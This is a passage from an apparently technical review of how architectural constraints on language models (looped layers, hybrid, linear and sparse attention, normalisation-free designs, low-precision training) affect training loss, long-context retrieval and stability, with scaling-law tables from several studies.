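The rows that match compute are the most relevant to training cost. Their results differ because dense models and mixtures of experts lose different things when they reuse weights. Most of the dense penalty seems to come from having fewer parameters, not from running the same layers again. *SMELT* cites a consistent result by Lee and colleagues, in which looped mixtures of experts performed worse than ordinary ones that had the same compute but more stored parameters.

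### Better reasoning than the loss suggests

Looped models sometimes do better on reasoning tasks than their loss would predict. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Saunshi and colleagues that compared a 12-layer block run twice with 24 separate layers, after training on 250 billion tokens. The looped model's loss was about 0.07 nats higher, yet it averaged 34.3% on mathematical word problems, against 29.3% for the ordinary model. The benefit did not extend to heavier sharing. With 24 layers still executed, eight layers run three times scored 0.9 points below the ordinary model, six run four times scored 0.5 above it, and four run six times scored 4.5 below. *CHASE* (2026) reports a milder version of this pattern, in which looped models had higher losses than unlooped ones at equal compute but stayed competitive on average across other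 tasks.

*SMELT* tests this effect most carefully. It uses the unlooped models to fit a curve that predicts each benchmark score from loss. The looped models scored above this curve by an average of 0.9 points on Core and 1.3 on MMLU. The excess on Core grew from 0.5 points in the smallest models to 1.2 in the largest, where the biggest gain was on symbolic problem solving. Looping also helped more on long documents than on short ones.

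One possible reason for the gain is that the model attends to more useful tokens on the second pass. The researchers gave a model examples of correctly closed brackets and a new sequence to complete, then tracked the attention head that mattered most for the task. On the first pass, 60% of the head's attention went to the opening token of the text, which carries no useful information, and 24% went to the answers in the examples. On the second pass, 2% went to the opening token and 85% to the answers. This describes one head in one task, and the researchers say they have not established what causes the gain.

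Schwethelm and colleagues found a less clear advantage. Using the loss on correct answers in place of ordinary loss, they estimated φ at 0.58 for factual questions and 0.71 for reading comprehension, so looping hurts performance less on both than ordinary loss implies. Their results for mathematics and simple reasoning tasks were too noisy to fit. In the run at 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the looped model trailed by 0.081 nats on factual questions and 0.028 on mathematical word problems, and was level on the reasoning tasks. A dense looped model has fewer parameters for storing facts, so a benchmark of mostly factual questions would make looping look more harmful than a benchmark of reasoning problems would.

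## Experiments that restrict or replace attention

Restricting attention limits how much of the earlier text each token can use. How much this hurts performance depends on the length of the text and on how often predictions need information from far back in it.

### Full attention and three ways to limit it

In full attention, the model turns each token's vector into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token t with the keys of all tokens up to t, converts the scores into weights with softmax, and adds up the values in those proportions:

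$$O_t = \sum_{s \le t} \text{softmax}_s\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v_s$$

Attention over a text of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons, so 32,768 tokens take 64 times as many as 4,096. Comparing tokens and mixing their values takes about 7% of training compute for a 14-billion-parameter model on texts of 4,096 tokens and about 36% on texts of 32,768, according to the formula for counting operations in *CoWindow Attention* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026).

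A sliding window uses the same formula but sums over only the last w tokens. Information from tokens further back can reach the current token only through intermediate tokens, over several layers.

Learned sparse selection adds a lightweight step that picks which earlier tokens receive full attention. MoBA, from Moonshot AI, divides the earlier text into blocks, compares the query with the average key of each block, and attends only to the best-scoring blocks. DeepSeek's sparse attention (DSA) scores every pair of tokens with a lightweight scorer in low-precision arithmetic, then keeps the few hundred or few thousand highest-scoring earlier tokens for each query. In both methods, the computation needed for selection still grows with the square of the text length, but each comparison takes much less computation than in full attention.

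A recurrent layer replaces the growing list of keys and values with a matrix S of fixed size. In the simplest version, called Lightning attention,

$$S_t = \gamma S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad O_t = S_t q_t$$

where γ is slightly below 1, so older entries fade. Multiplying S by a query returns a mixture of the stored values, weighted by how well the query matches each key. Gated DeltaNet (GDN), the version in Olmo Hybrid, first erases what S held under a similar key and then writes the new value. Each GDN head in that model has keys of 96 numbers, and at most 96 such vectors can be mutually perpendicular, so a head can hold at most 96 values without interference between them. The compensation is memory. To remember 32,768 tokens, a full-attention layer in a model like Olmo 3 7B needs 128 MiB when groups of heads share keys and values. A window of 4,096 tokens needs 16 MiB, and a GDN layer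 needs about 1 MiB.

### Why hybrids keep some full attention

A fixed-size state loses individual facts as the text gets longer, as the proofs about recall predict. Merrill and colleagues compared released models on RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine information in long documents. Falcon Mamba, a purely recurrent model with 7 billion parameters, scored 68 on texts of about 4,000 tokens, 24 at 16,000 and zero at 64,000. Olmo Hybrid, which uses attention in only a quarter of its layers, scored 93, 90 and 85 at the same lengths. The two models are similar in size and were trained on similar amounts of text, but the training data differed, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

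Han, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Every Attention Matters*, describe the same weakness in linear attention, the family of recurrent layers that includes Lightning. It matched full attention on most tasks but fell behind on retrieval, so their Ring-linear models put one full-attention layer after every four or seven linear ones. They also point out that linear attention saves much compute only on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens, while most pretraining uses texts of 4,000 to 8,000. At those lengths, any training advantage of a hybrid has to come mainly from learning more from each token.

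### Olmo Hybrid's scaling laws

Merrill and colleagues tested whether hybrids learn more per token by training a transformer based on Olmo 3, a purely recurrent GDN model and a hybrid with attention in one of every four layers. They trained each design at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model had one long training run, in which they lowered the learning rate to zero at 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens per parameter to get five usable measurements. All three designs used the same data, optimiser settings, depth, width and number of heads. Their parameter counts differed somewhat, so the fits use the actual counts.

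When all the constants in the Chinchilla law were allowed to vary, the uncertainty was too wide to separate the designs. The researchers then fixed both exponents at 0.22, which left one robust difference, in the data coefficient B. It was 83.7 for the hybrid (95% interval 80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the transformer (88.7 to 102.0). At an exponent of 0.22, the hybrid needs about 1.8 times fewer tokens to bring its loss from finite data down to the same level. Because this fit assumes equal exponents, it cannot show whether the advantage grows with scale.

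The free fits predicted the losses of much larger models well, with an error of 0.28% for both 7-billion-parameter models and 1.69% for Olmo 3 32B. But the 1.69% error is about 0.03 nats, as large as the measured difference between Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B (2.17 against 2.14), and the real 32-billion-parameter transformer had a lower loss than predicted. At 10²² FLOP, the projected losses are 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.14 nats in the hybrid's favour to 0.06 in the transformer's.

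The projected saving in training tokens rises from about 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion. Both figures are for a target loss of 2.474, the lowest in the sweep. A 1-billion-parameter model reached that loss on roughly 160 billion tokens, so under the fitted law a 70-billion-parameter model would reach it on far less than one token per parameter. No developer would stop training such a model that early, and the saving at a realistic stopping point could be quite different.

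The forecast that the purely recurrent model overtakes the transformer somewhere between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters is the most interesting and the least certain, because it rests on fitted exponents whose differences are not statistically significant. The recurrent model's loss falls more slowly with size than the transformer's (0.183 against 0.252) and slightly faster with data (0.227 against 0.213), so small recurrent models are held back mainly by their size, and that handicap fades in large ones.

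The same models' average error on mathematics, code and question-answering tasks suggests the opposite trend. The table gives this error in bits per byte, where lower is better.

| Nominal size | Transformer | Purely recurrent (GDN) | Hybrid with GDN | Hybrid with Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 1.155 | 1.080 | 1.077 | 1.130 |
| 190 million | 0.950 | 0.895 | 0.891 | 0.921 |
| 760 million | 0.747 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.732 |
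| 1 billion | 0.682 | 0.677 | 0.669 | 0.698 |

The purely recurrent model's lead over the transformer shrinks from 6% to under 1%. If this trend continued, the transformer would overtake it soon after 1 billion parameters. The hybrid built on Mamba-2, another recurrent layer, leads the transformer up to 760 million parameters and trails it at 1 billion. Actual parameter counts vary within each row, so small differences mean little, but the narrowing is hard to reconcile with a forecast that recurrent models improve relative to transformers as both grow.

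Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers use sliding windows of 4,096 tokens, and Olmo Hybrid replaces exactly those layers with recurrent layers. The 7-billion-parameter comparison therefore tests recurrence against sliding-window attention, and it provides little evidence about how either compares with full attention in every layer. If the small transformers in the sweep also use Olmo 3's windows, the scaling laws have the same limitation.

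### Equal loss, unequal memory for distant text

In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared a baseline that uses full attention in every layer with six hybrids that alternate full-attention layers with layers that need less computation. Three of the hybrids used attention limited to windows of 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens, and the others used Lightning, Mamba-2 and GDN. The models had 15 to 104 million parameters, not counting the table that converts tokens into vectors, and trained on 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter in passages of up to 16,000 tokens. The researchers adjusted the layers that replaced full attention so that every design had nearly the same number of parameters, though Mamba-2 ended up 5% to 8% larger. They also trained two of the designs at 477 million parameters to check their extrapolation from the smaller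 models.

They scored every model by ordinary loss on web pages averaging 498 tokens and by LongPPL, which averages loss only over tokens that depend on distant text. To find these tokens, they gave long government reports to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and marked each token that it predicted well with the full text but much worse with only a nearby chunk.

The seven designs had nearly identical loss curves. Their LongPPL curves, which track only distance-dependent tokens, were far apart early in training, with the 2,048-token window clearly worst, but converged as training continued. LongPPL also improved much faster than loss. In the smallest GDN hybrid, a tenfold increase in training text cut ordinary loss from 4.37 to 3.94 nats, while the average loss on distance-dependent tokens fell from about 4.5 to 2.4.

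Surprisingly, the widest window did worst. Qiao and colleagues explain this by which layers retrieve information. When they limited the full-attention layers of trained hybrids to about 2,048 tokens, LongPPL became much worse in every design. Similarly limiting the more efficient layers barely mattered, even for recurrent layers that can in principle carry information indefinitely. In a second test, they hid one of eight numbers in a long text and trained a simple classifier to identify the number from each layer's output. In the hybrids, the classifier's accuracy rose almost only at full-attention layers in the middle of the network.

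Retrieval therefore depends on retrieval heads, which are full-attention heads that learn to find distant text, and the more efficient layers affect how soon these heads form. A 2,048-token window already supplies most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so training does little to make the full-attention layers use more distant text. The researchers call this "Large-Window Laziness". With a 128-token window, much of the useful text lies outside it, so the full-attention layers have to retrieve that text. They found that the influence of earlier tokens on Llama's predictions falls to a flat minimum beyond about 2,048 tokens, and that the retrieval heads in the wide-window model stayed unfocused for longer. These findings fit the explanation but do not rule out others.

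The convergence is encouraging for constrained designs, but the fitted formula has no irreducible-loss term, so it cannot represent a deficit that persists at unlimited scale. The designs also converged only after several hundred tokens per parameter. Olmo 3 32B trained on about 170, near the low end of the range where the designs still differed. If convergence depends on tokens per parameter, a large model could finish training before its retrieval ability catches up.

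Changing the full-attention layers helped more than changing the layers that need less computation. Qiao and colleagues removed positional encodings from the full-attention layers of the 128-token hybrid. All the models in this table were trained on about 100 billion tokens, and their sizes include the token embedding table.

| Model | RULER, 0.22 billion parameters | RULER, 0.66 billion parameters | Short tasks, 0.66 billion parameters |
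|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 25.1 | 47.2 | 40.5 |
| 128-token window hybrid | 35.3 | 46.1 | 41.3 |
| Same hybrid without position signals | 44.8 | 52.9 | 41.3 |

The plain hybrid's ten-point lead on RULER disappeared when the model tripled in size, and the modified hybrid's lead fell from 20 points to 6. When Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 used the same method of extending context, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 on 64,000-token texts and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. Dropping the position signals after training raised Olmo Hybrid's score to 85.0, so more than half of its 14-point lead over Olmo 3 came from a change unrelated to replacing windows with recurrence.

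The three hybrid studies differ on how much full attention a large model needs. Merrill and colleagues found that using attention in one layer out of eight was competitive in small models but slightly worse than one in four in larger models. Han and colleagues found that one in eight did well at high compute budgets. Qiao and colleagues found that using full attention in one layer out of four was worse than one in two on LongPPL in small models but caught up as models grew. At a fixed ratio, a deeper model has more full-attention layers, which could explain the last two results but not the first.

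### Fits for linear and sparse attention

Han and colleagues fitted training loss against compute for Ring-linear's hybrid designs, which had lower loss than full attention throughout. They published the curves without coefficients, so readers cannot calculate a compute penalty or check whether the exponents differ. Changing the schedule on which the linear layers' memory fades lowered training loss by about 0.04 nats, as much as Olmo Hybrid's whole projected advantage at 10²² FLOP. A poorly chosen schedule could therefore make linear attention look like a bad idea.

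Gerami, Madani and Duraiswami (2026), in *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers*, trained image-text models with 22, 86 and 304 million parameters and concluded that linear attention scales like standard attention. Their fitted losses are 376 N^(−0.332) for linear attention and 593 N^(−0.362) for standard attention, where N is the number of parameters. These formulas put linear attention's loss 5% higher in the smallest model and 14% higher in the largest. Three sizes cannot establish that the exponents differ, but they do not support the claim that the gap stays constant either. The comparison does not account for linear attention using less compute at equal size.

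Shi and colleagues ran the largest sweep of sparse designs. They trained models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on texts of 4,096 tokens, using about 20 tokens per parameter, and then for a shorter stage on texts of 32,768 tokens. In their own design, CoWindow attention, every head sees the most recent tokens and the start of the text, and the text in between is divided equally among eight groups of heads, so the heads together cover the whole text. They held depth, width, data and training settings fixed and plotted perplexity, the exponential of loss, against total training compute. At 14 billion parameters, CoWindow's perplexity was within 0.01 of full attention's after the long-text stage, with 28.5% less compute. In the 4,096-token stage the saving was only 3.1%.

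The compute that sparse attention saves depends on model size as well as text length. Comparing tokens takes a smaller share of compute in a larger model, because that work grows more slowly with width than the rest of the network's. On 32,768-token texts, the researchers' counting formula gives a saving of about 64% for their 0.6-billion-parameter model and about 30% at 14 billion parameters. A test on a small model would therefore exaggerate the saving in a large model trained on texts of the same length.

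A companion paper, *MassAlloc Attention* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026), took a milder approach. The model still compares every pair of tokens, so the work stays quadratic, but it uses the scores to skip the remaining steps for stretches of text that would receive almost no weight. At 14 billion parameters, perplexity stayed within 0.001 of full attention's, with 23.1% less compute on long texts. On texts longer than about 8,000 tokens, the average token needed full processing for only about 1,000 earlier positions, but those positions varied from case to case. For the same total work, an allocation based on position alone left out about 30 times as much attention weight as one that adapted to the scores. A fixed window can therefore be large enough on average and still miss important tokens.

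| Study | What the comparison holds equal | Loss relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill and colleagues | Depth, width, heads and tokens per parameter | Lower for the GDN hybrid |
| Qiao and colleagues | Parameters (nearly), text and training settings | Nearly identical for all six hybrids |
| Han and colleagues | Training compute | Lower for the hybrids |
| Gerami and colleagues | Layers, width and data | Higher for linear attention, by a growing margin |
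| Shi and colleagues (both papers) | Depth, width, text and training settings | Nearly identical, with less compute |

### What the average loss hides

In the government reports that Qiao and colleagues studied, an average of 78 tokens out of 13,317 (about 0.6%) depended on distant text. Even one extra nat of loss on each of those tokens would raise the average loss by only 0.006 nats, about the size of the smallest forecasting error in Olmo Hybrid's scaling laws.

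Targeted tests show much larger differences. Shi and colleagues had models memorise 256 random pairs within a text of 8,192 tokens and then recall them. Full attention got 90.0% right, CoWindow 89.7%, DSA 53.7%, MoBA 50.1% and a plain sliding window 5.3%. CoWindow's accuracy fell to 21.3% when all eight groups of heads attended to the same eighth of the distant text, with window width unchanged.

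The gap between designs was much smaller on RULER, where the 14-billion-parameter models scored 89.4 with full attention, 87.7 with DSA and 87.2 with MoBA at 32,000 tokens. It unexpectedly widened again on competition mathematics problems, where full attention scored 62.5, DSA 56.0 and MoBA 39.0. These comparisons need some caution because Shi and colleagues were testing rival designs against their own, and some of the scores are surprisingly high. Their full-attention model solved 90% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after about 330 billion training tokens, while Olmo 3 7B solved 75% after nearly 6 trillion. Differences in evaluation method may account for some of that.

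Olmo Hybrid also produced unexpected results when Merrill and colleagues gave it part of the post-training used for Olmo 3, with nearly the same examples. It scored 4.5 points higher than Olmo 3 on MMLU but solved only 10% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 24% for Olmo 3. The researchers suspect that the examples suited Olmo 3's architecture better and that small numerical errors build up in the hybrid's recurrent state. Neither problem would have appeared in pretraining loss.

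Long-context scores can also make a constraint look worse than it is if they are measured too early in training. In Qiao and colleagues' experiments, the 2,048-token window had a deficit after 100 tokens per parameter that mostly disappeared with more training. Distinguishing a delay from a lasting loss of ability requires measurements at several training budgets, including the number of tokens per parameter that the full-size model will receive.

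## Normalisation and number precision, where costs can appear late

A constraint on attention can look worse early in training than at the end. Changes to normalisation and number precision often show the opposite pattern, where the model matches its baseline in a small or short run but falls behind or fails in a larger or longer one.

### What normalisation does and why researchers want to change it

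The most common normalisation layer, LayerNorm, takes the vector x that represents one token and computes

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = g\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + b$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in that vector, and g and b are learned adjustments. RMSNorm, which many recent language models use instead, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In both versions, a vector that has grown very large enters the next layer at an ordinary size.

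The division makes a model's internal computation harder to trace. Every earlier component contributes to σ, so the effect of any one component on the output depends on all the others. Interpretability researchers usually treat σ as fixed when they estimate how much each attention head raises or lowers the score of the correct next token. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, 2025) checked this shortcut on GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. The shortcut's average error was 49% of the average true effect.

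Normalisation also takes time. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced the normalisation layers of a 7-billion-parameter model with a simpler function and cut its training time by about 8%.

### Dynamic Tanh and its successors

That function, Dynamic Tanh, is

$$\text{DyT}(x) = g\,\tanh(a x) + b$$

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight around zero and flattens out at −1 and 1. Zhu and colleagues chose it because LayerNorm layers in trained models behaved similarly, keeping about 99% of values almost in proportion and squashing the few extreme ones. Dynamic Tanh applies tanh to each number separately, with one learned scale a per layer, so it needs no statistics from the rest of the vector. *SCALAR* (2025), an interpretability study, used Dynamic Tanh because treating numbers separately makes it practical to calculate how each output of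 a feed-forward block depends on each input.

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA models (a design from Meta) at four sizes, each on 200 billion tokens.

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Loss with RMSNorm | Loss with Dynamic Tanh | Best starting value of a (attention / elsewhere) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 29 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 0.8 / 0.2 |
| 13 billion | 15 | 1.53 | 1.54 | 0.6 / 0.15 |
| 34 billion | 6 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.2 / 0.05 |
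| 70 billion | 3 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.2 / 0.05 |

The loss gap seems to close with scale, and the average score on 15 language tasks was identical at every size. But the larger models were also trained on far less text per parameter, so we can't tell from the table how a 70-billion-parameter model would do after a full-length run. Rounding the losses to two decimals could also hide a gap big enough to matter at scale.

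The best starting value of a fell as the vectors became wider but almost didn't change with depth. Most of the image models that Zhu and colleagues tested worked well with any value from 0.5 to 1.2, but a large one diverged above 0.6. A developer who reused a small model's setting could therefore see a large run fail and wrongly blame the design.

A test with too little text can instead hide the harm from replacing LayerNorm. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compared LayerNorm with Dynamic Tanh in a 64-million-parameter model. After training on 1 million tokens, the Dynamic Tanh model had the lower validation loss (6.82 against 9.38), because the LayerNorm model had memorised its training set. With 118 million tokens, the Dynamic Tanh model had the higher loss (4.31 against 3.63). That gap is much larger than any in the LLaMA runs. Part of it may come from the scale of 2.0 used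 in this test, since Zhu and colleagues found 1.0 best for narrow language models.

Critics of Dynamic Tanh have focused on the information it loses. *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (2026) points out that inputs of 10 and 100 give the same output once tanh flattens out, whereas RMSNorm preserves their ratio. *SeeDNorm* (2025) adds that Dynamic Tanh cannot adjust gradients to the size of the input vector, as RMSNorm does. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) argues that Dynamic Tanh does not guarantee stable training at scale, and proposes a variant that ties the input range to each token's statistics. The variant restores stability by bringing back some of the dependence on the whole vector that made normalisation hard to trace.

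Another successor, Derf, uses a slightly different S-shaped curve. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025), it beat LayerNorm, RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh on image, speech and DNA tasks. The researchers attribute most of the gain to better generalisation, not to a closer fit to the training data. This gain may matter less in language pretraining, where a model sees most of its text only once and the difficulty is fitting it.

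### nGPT: a stricter constraint that kept its lead

nGPT, the normalised transformer, keeps every embedding, every hidden state and every vector in the weight matrices at length 1. The original paper, *nGPT* (2024), reported that it needed 4 to 20 times fewer training steps than a standard transformer for the same accuracy. Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, then tested it at Nvidia on mixtures of experts that combine attention with recurrent Mamba-2 layers.

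| Total parameters | Training tokens | Baseline validation loss | nGPT validation loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 88 billion | 1.644 | 1.588 | −0.055 |
| 2 billion | 140 billion | 1.523 | 1.483 | −0.040 |
| 4 billion | 215 billion | 1.433 | 1.393 | −0.040 |
| 7 billion | 310 billion | 1.368 | 1.331 | −0.037 |
| 14 billion | 560 billion | 1.283 | 1.249 | −0.034 |
| 30 billion | 1 trillion | 1.211 | 1.175 | −0.036 |

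nGPT's lead over the baseline shrinks in nats but stays between 2.6% and 3.4% of the loss. Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimate that loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.054, so the baseline would need 1.6 to 1.9 times as much compute to match nGPT at every size. In the learning curves at 30 billion parameters, nGPT reaches the baseline's loss with about half the tokens, though each token takes about 6% longer. The compute penalty looks like a constant factor well below 1.

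However, the comparison does not isolate the constraint, because the nGPT models also had a modified optimiser, a different learning-rate schedule and several safeguards against sudden jumps in the weights. The optimiser change alone saved 15% to 20% of the tokens in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The researchers also retuned the learning rate by size, and the constant that sets its peak halved between the 4-billion and 30-billion models. The results are therefore evidence for the whole recipe, and weaker evidence for unit-length vectors on their own.

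### Removing LayerNorm from a trained model

Baroni and colleagues trained with normalisation and removed it afterwards. They replaced σ in one LayerNorm layer with a fixed number, its recent average, and continued training briefly until the loss settled before moving on to the next layer. Removing all the LayerNorm layers at once ruined the model. To keep training stable, they added a loss term that penalises differences in σ between tokens.

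The table shows the loss gap between each model without LayerNorm and a control that had the same extra training but kept its LayerNorm. The extra training used OpenWebText. The Pile is a broader collection, and its filtered version leaves out passages with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as control characters.

| Model | Extra training steps | Gap on OpenWebText | Gap on The Pile, filtered | Gap on The Pile, unfiltered |
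|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 0.067 | 0.065 | 0.034 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.127 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 127.8 |

On text like the training data, the gap in loss between GPT-2 models with and without LayerNorm is small and, if anything, lower in the larger models. On unfiltered text the gap grows with each step up in size, and in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) the average loss explodes because of a very small number of passages. The median loss for GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm is 1.09, against 1.01 for the original model. Baroni and colleagues think the model is wildly overconfident on those few passages. All the models without LayerNorm are overconfident to some degree, and the neurons that normally help GPT-2 regulate its confidence no longer have any effect. Evaluating only on text like the training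 data would not have revealed the failure in GPT-2 XL.

With σ fixed, the error of the shortcut for crediting attention heads fell from 49% to zero. A second interpretability method, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping one internal value for another, became no more accurate, so other parts of the network must limit its accuracy.

The extra training grew only 2.7-fold as parameters grew twelvefold, though training longer did not close the gap to the control. However, an early version of the procedure without the added loss term worked on GPT-2 Small but failed on larger models, and the two largest needed expensive retuning. The study tested only the GPT-2 family, so it does not show whether these trends continue beyond sizes that are small by current standards.

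### Failures with a threshold

Training diverges when activations or weight updates grow until the loss shoots up and does not recover. The compute penalty is a poor measure of this problem. It can be close to 1 at every model size that trains successfully and then become infinite, because extra compute does not fix a diverging run. A scaling law fitted to the successful runs does not predict this jump.

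By 2023, several teams had reported instabilities in large transformers that did not occur in small ones with the same settings, but few researchers had the computing resources to reproduce them. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced two of these instabilities in small models by training them at unusually high learning rates. The scores inside attention grew uncontrollably, and the output scores drifted away from the log-probabilities they should represent. The remedies that had worked in large models worked equally well in the small ones. In two cases, the researchers could predict an instability from how activations and gradients grew.

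Researchers can test a safety-motivated design the same way, by raising the learning rate in small versions of the constrained model and its baseline to see which fails first. In Zhu and colleagues' image models, increasing either the model size or the learning rate pushed both LayerNorm and Dynamic Tanh towards divergence. But a learning-rate test might not catch a failure that comes from depth.

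Hyper-connections, which helped Schwethelm and colleagues' looped models, fail in that way. When every layer mixes the parallel versions of the token vectors, the effects multiply from layer to layer. If two vectors start out equal and each layer replaces each one with 0.8 of itself plus 0.3 of the other, both grow by a factor of 1.1 per layer. After 20 layers they are 6.7 times their original size, which a model might tolerate, but after 60 they are about 300 times their original size.

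Researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek met this problem when they stacked many layers, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the company's V4 models. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced their solution, which constrains the mixing weights so that none is negative and each row and column adds up to 1. In the example, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would satisfy the rule, and the vectors would keep their size at any depth. In tests with 27 billion parameters, reproduced in *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026), the constrained version had steadier loss and gradients than the unconstrained one. DeepSeek then used the constrained version in V4.

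The constraint rules out some useful mixtures, which *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) calls an intrinsic bottleneck on what the layers can express. A developer would see only this drawback in a shallow model, where the unconstrained version trains without trouble. The constraint starts to help once the model is deep enough for the unconstrained version to fail.

### Low precision: two findings that seem to clash

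Computers store each weight with a fixed number of bits, usually 16 during training. Rounding to fewer bits, known as quantisation, saves memory and time but limits how much information each weight can hold. Two research groups reported trends in 2024 that appear to contradict each other.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 models and then rounded their weights to lower precision. The resulting increase in loss, δ, followed

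$$\delta = c\,\frac{D^{p}}{N^{q}}\,e^{-P/s}$$

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits after rounding, and c, p, q and s are fitted constants. More training text made the damage worse. In some small models, extra training eventually raised the loss after rounding, so the additional compute did harm. The researchers suggest that a model trained on more text packs more information into each weight, which makes rounding more destructive.

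The other group built models whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. *BitNet* (2023) had already claimed that the original one-bit design scales much like a full-precision transformer. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that its successor's gap to 16-bit models closes with size. The table converts the 2024 paper's perplexities into loss gaps.

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Perplexity, 16-bit | Perplexity, three-valued weights | Loss gap (nats) |
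|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 143 | 12.33 | 12.87 | 0.043 |
| 1.3 billion | 77 | 11.25 | 11.29 | 0.004 |
| 3 billion | 33 | 10.04 | 9.91 | −0.013 |

Ma and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so their larger models had less text per parameter. Kumar and colleagues varied both model size and the amount of text. Their fitted values of p and q were similar, so the damage depends mainly on D/N, the number of tokens per parameter. Like Ma and colleagues, they found that low precision damages larger models less when the amount of text is fixed. Neither result shows that low precision becomes harmless at scale. If a developer increases text in proportion to model size, D/N stays constant and the loss gap from rounding stays roughly constant, so the compute penalty grows.

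*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) tested the tokens-per-parameter explanation directly by tracking models of fixed size as they trained on more text. It replicated the three-valued design at 120 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Both models kept up with their 16-bit counterparts at first. The smaller one then fell behind, and the larger one did so later in training, as expected.

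Some evidence fits this explanation less well. Ma and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, or about 670 per parameter, and it scored slightly higher on average than StableLM-3B, a 16-bit model (74.3 against 73.2). But a different developer trained StableLM and reported its scores, so differences in training could explain the result. Ma and colleagues' models were also trained with rounded weights and could adapt to them, while Kumar and colleagues' main result concerns rounding after training. Kumar and colleagues did find that models trained in low precision lose less when rounded further.

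### Does the penalty for low-precision training grow?

Kumar and colleagues modelled rounding during training as a cut in the number of effective parameters, and *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) does the same. If the cut is a fixed fraction, the compute penalty is constant, as with looped models. The best precision is then the same at every compute budget, and Kumar and colleagues put it at 7 to 8 bits.

Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, identify a rounding error that neither more parameters nor more training text removes. In their example, a weight's ideal value is 0.25, but it can only be a whole number. Training adjusts a precise hidden copy of the weight and rounds it at each step. The hidden copy keeps crossing the rounding boundary, so the rounded weight cycles through 1, 0, 0, 0 for as long as training lasts, and the loss never settles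 at the best available value. This raises the scaling law's irreducible loss, and the compute penalty grows with scale.

They tested the idea on 375 training runs with 280 to 910 million parameters, and on 84 published runs from another group. Leaving the persistent error from the forward pass out of the law tripled its error in forecasting held-out runs. The law also implies that the best precision rises with the compute budget. If 4-bit arithmetic runs three times as fast as 16-bit and 8-bit runs 1.8 times as fast, a developer should move the forward pass to 8 bits at around 10²⁰ FLOP and the rest of training at around 5 × 10²² FLOP. The largest runs used at most 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the second figure is an extrapolation by a factor of about 250.

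Low precision can also fail late in larger runs. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, trained models in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. With every layer in 4 bits, an 8-billion-parameter model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens. Earlier work had trained small models without trouble on a close variant of the same recipe, but in much shorter runs. Keeping the last 15% of the layers in 16 bits prevented the divergence. With that change, after a trillion tokens, the loss was up to 1.2% above the 16-bit baseline's for the 8-billion model and up to 0.81% above it for a mixture of experts with 30 billion total parameters. At the rate Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimate for their version of the 30-billion model, closing a 0.81% gap would take about 16% more compute, so 4-bit training is worthwhile if the hardware runs it faster by more than that.

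The ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often led at first. Agrusa and colleagues conclude that short runs can expose a catastrophic instability but cannot show which recipe will preserve accuracy in a long one. The gap to the baseline also widened near the end, when the learning rate fell. Nvidia's earlier study, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), reduced this gap from 1.5% to 0.5% for a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens by switching the forward pass to higher precision for the last 18% of training. Both results cover only pretraining, and MiniMax had precision problems later, during reinforcement learning.

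## What developers report from large training runs

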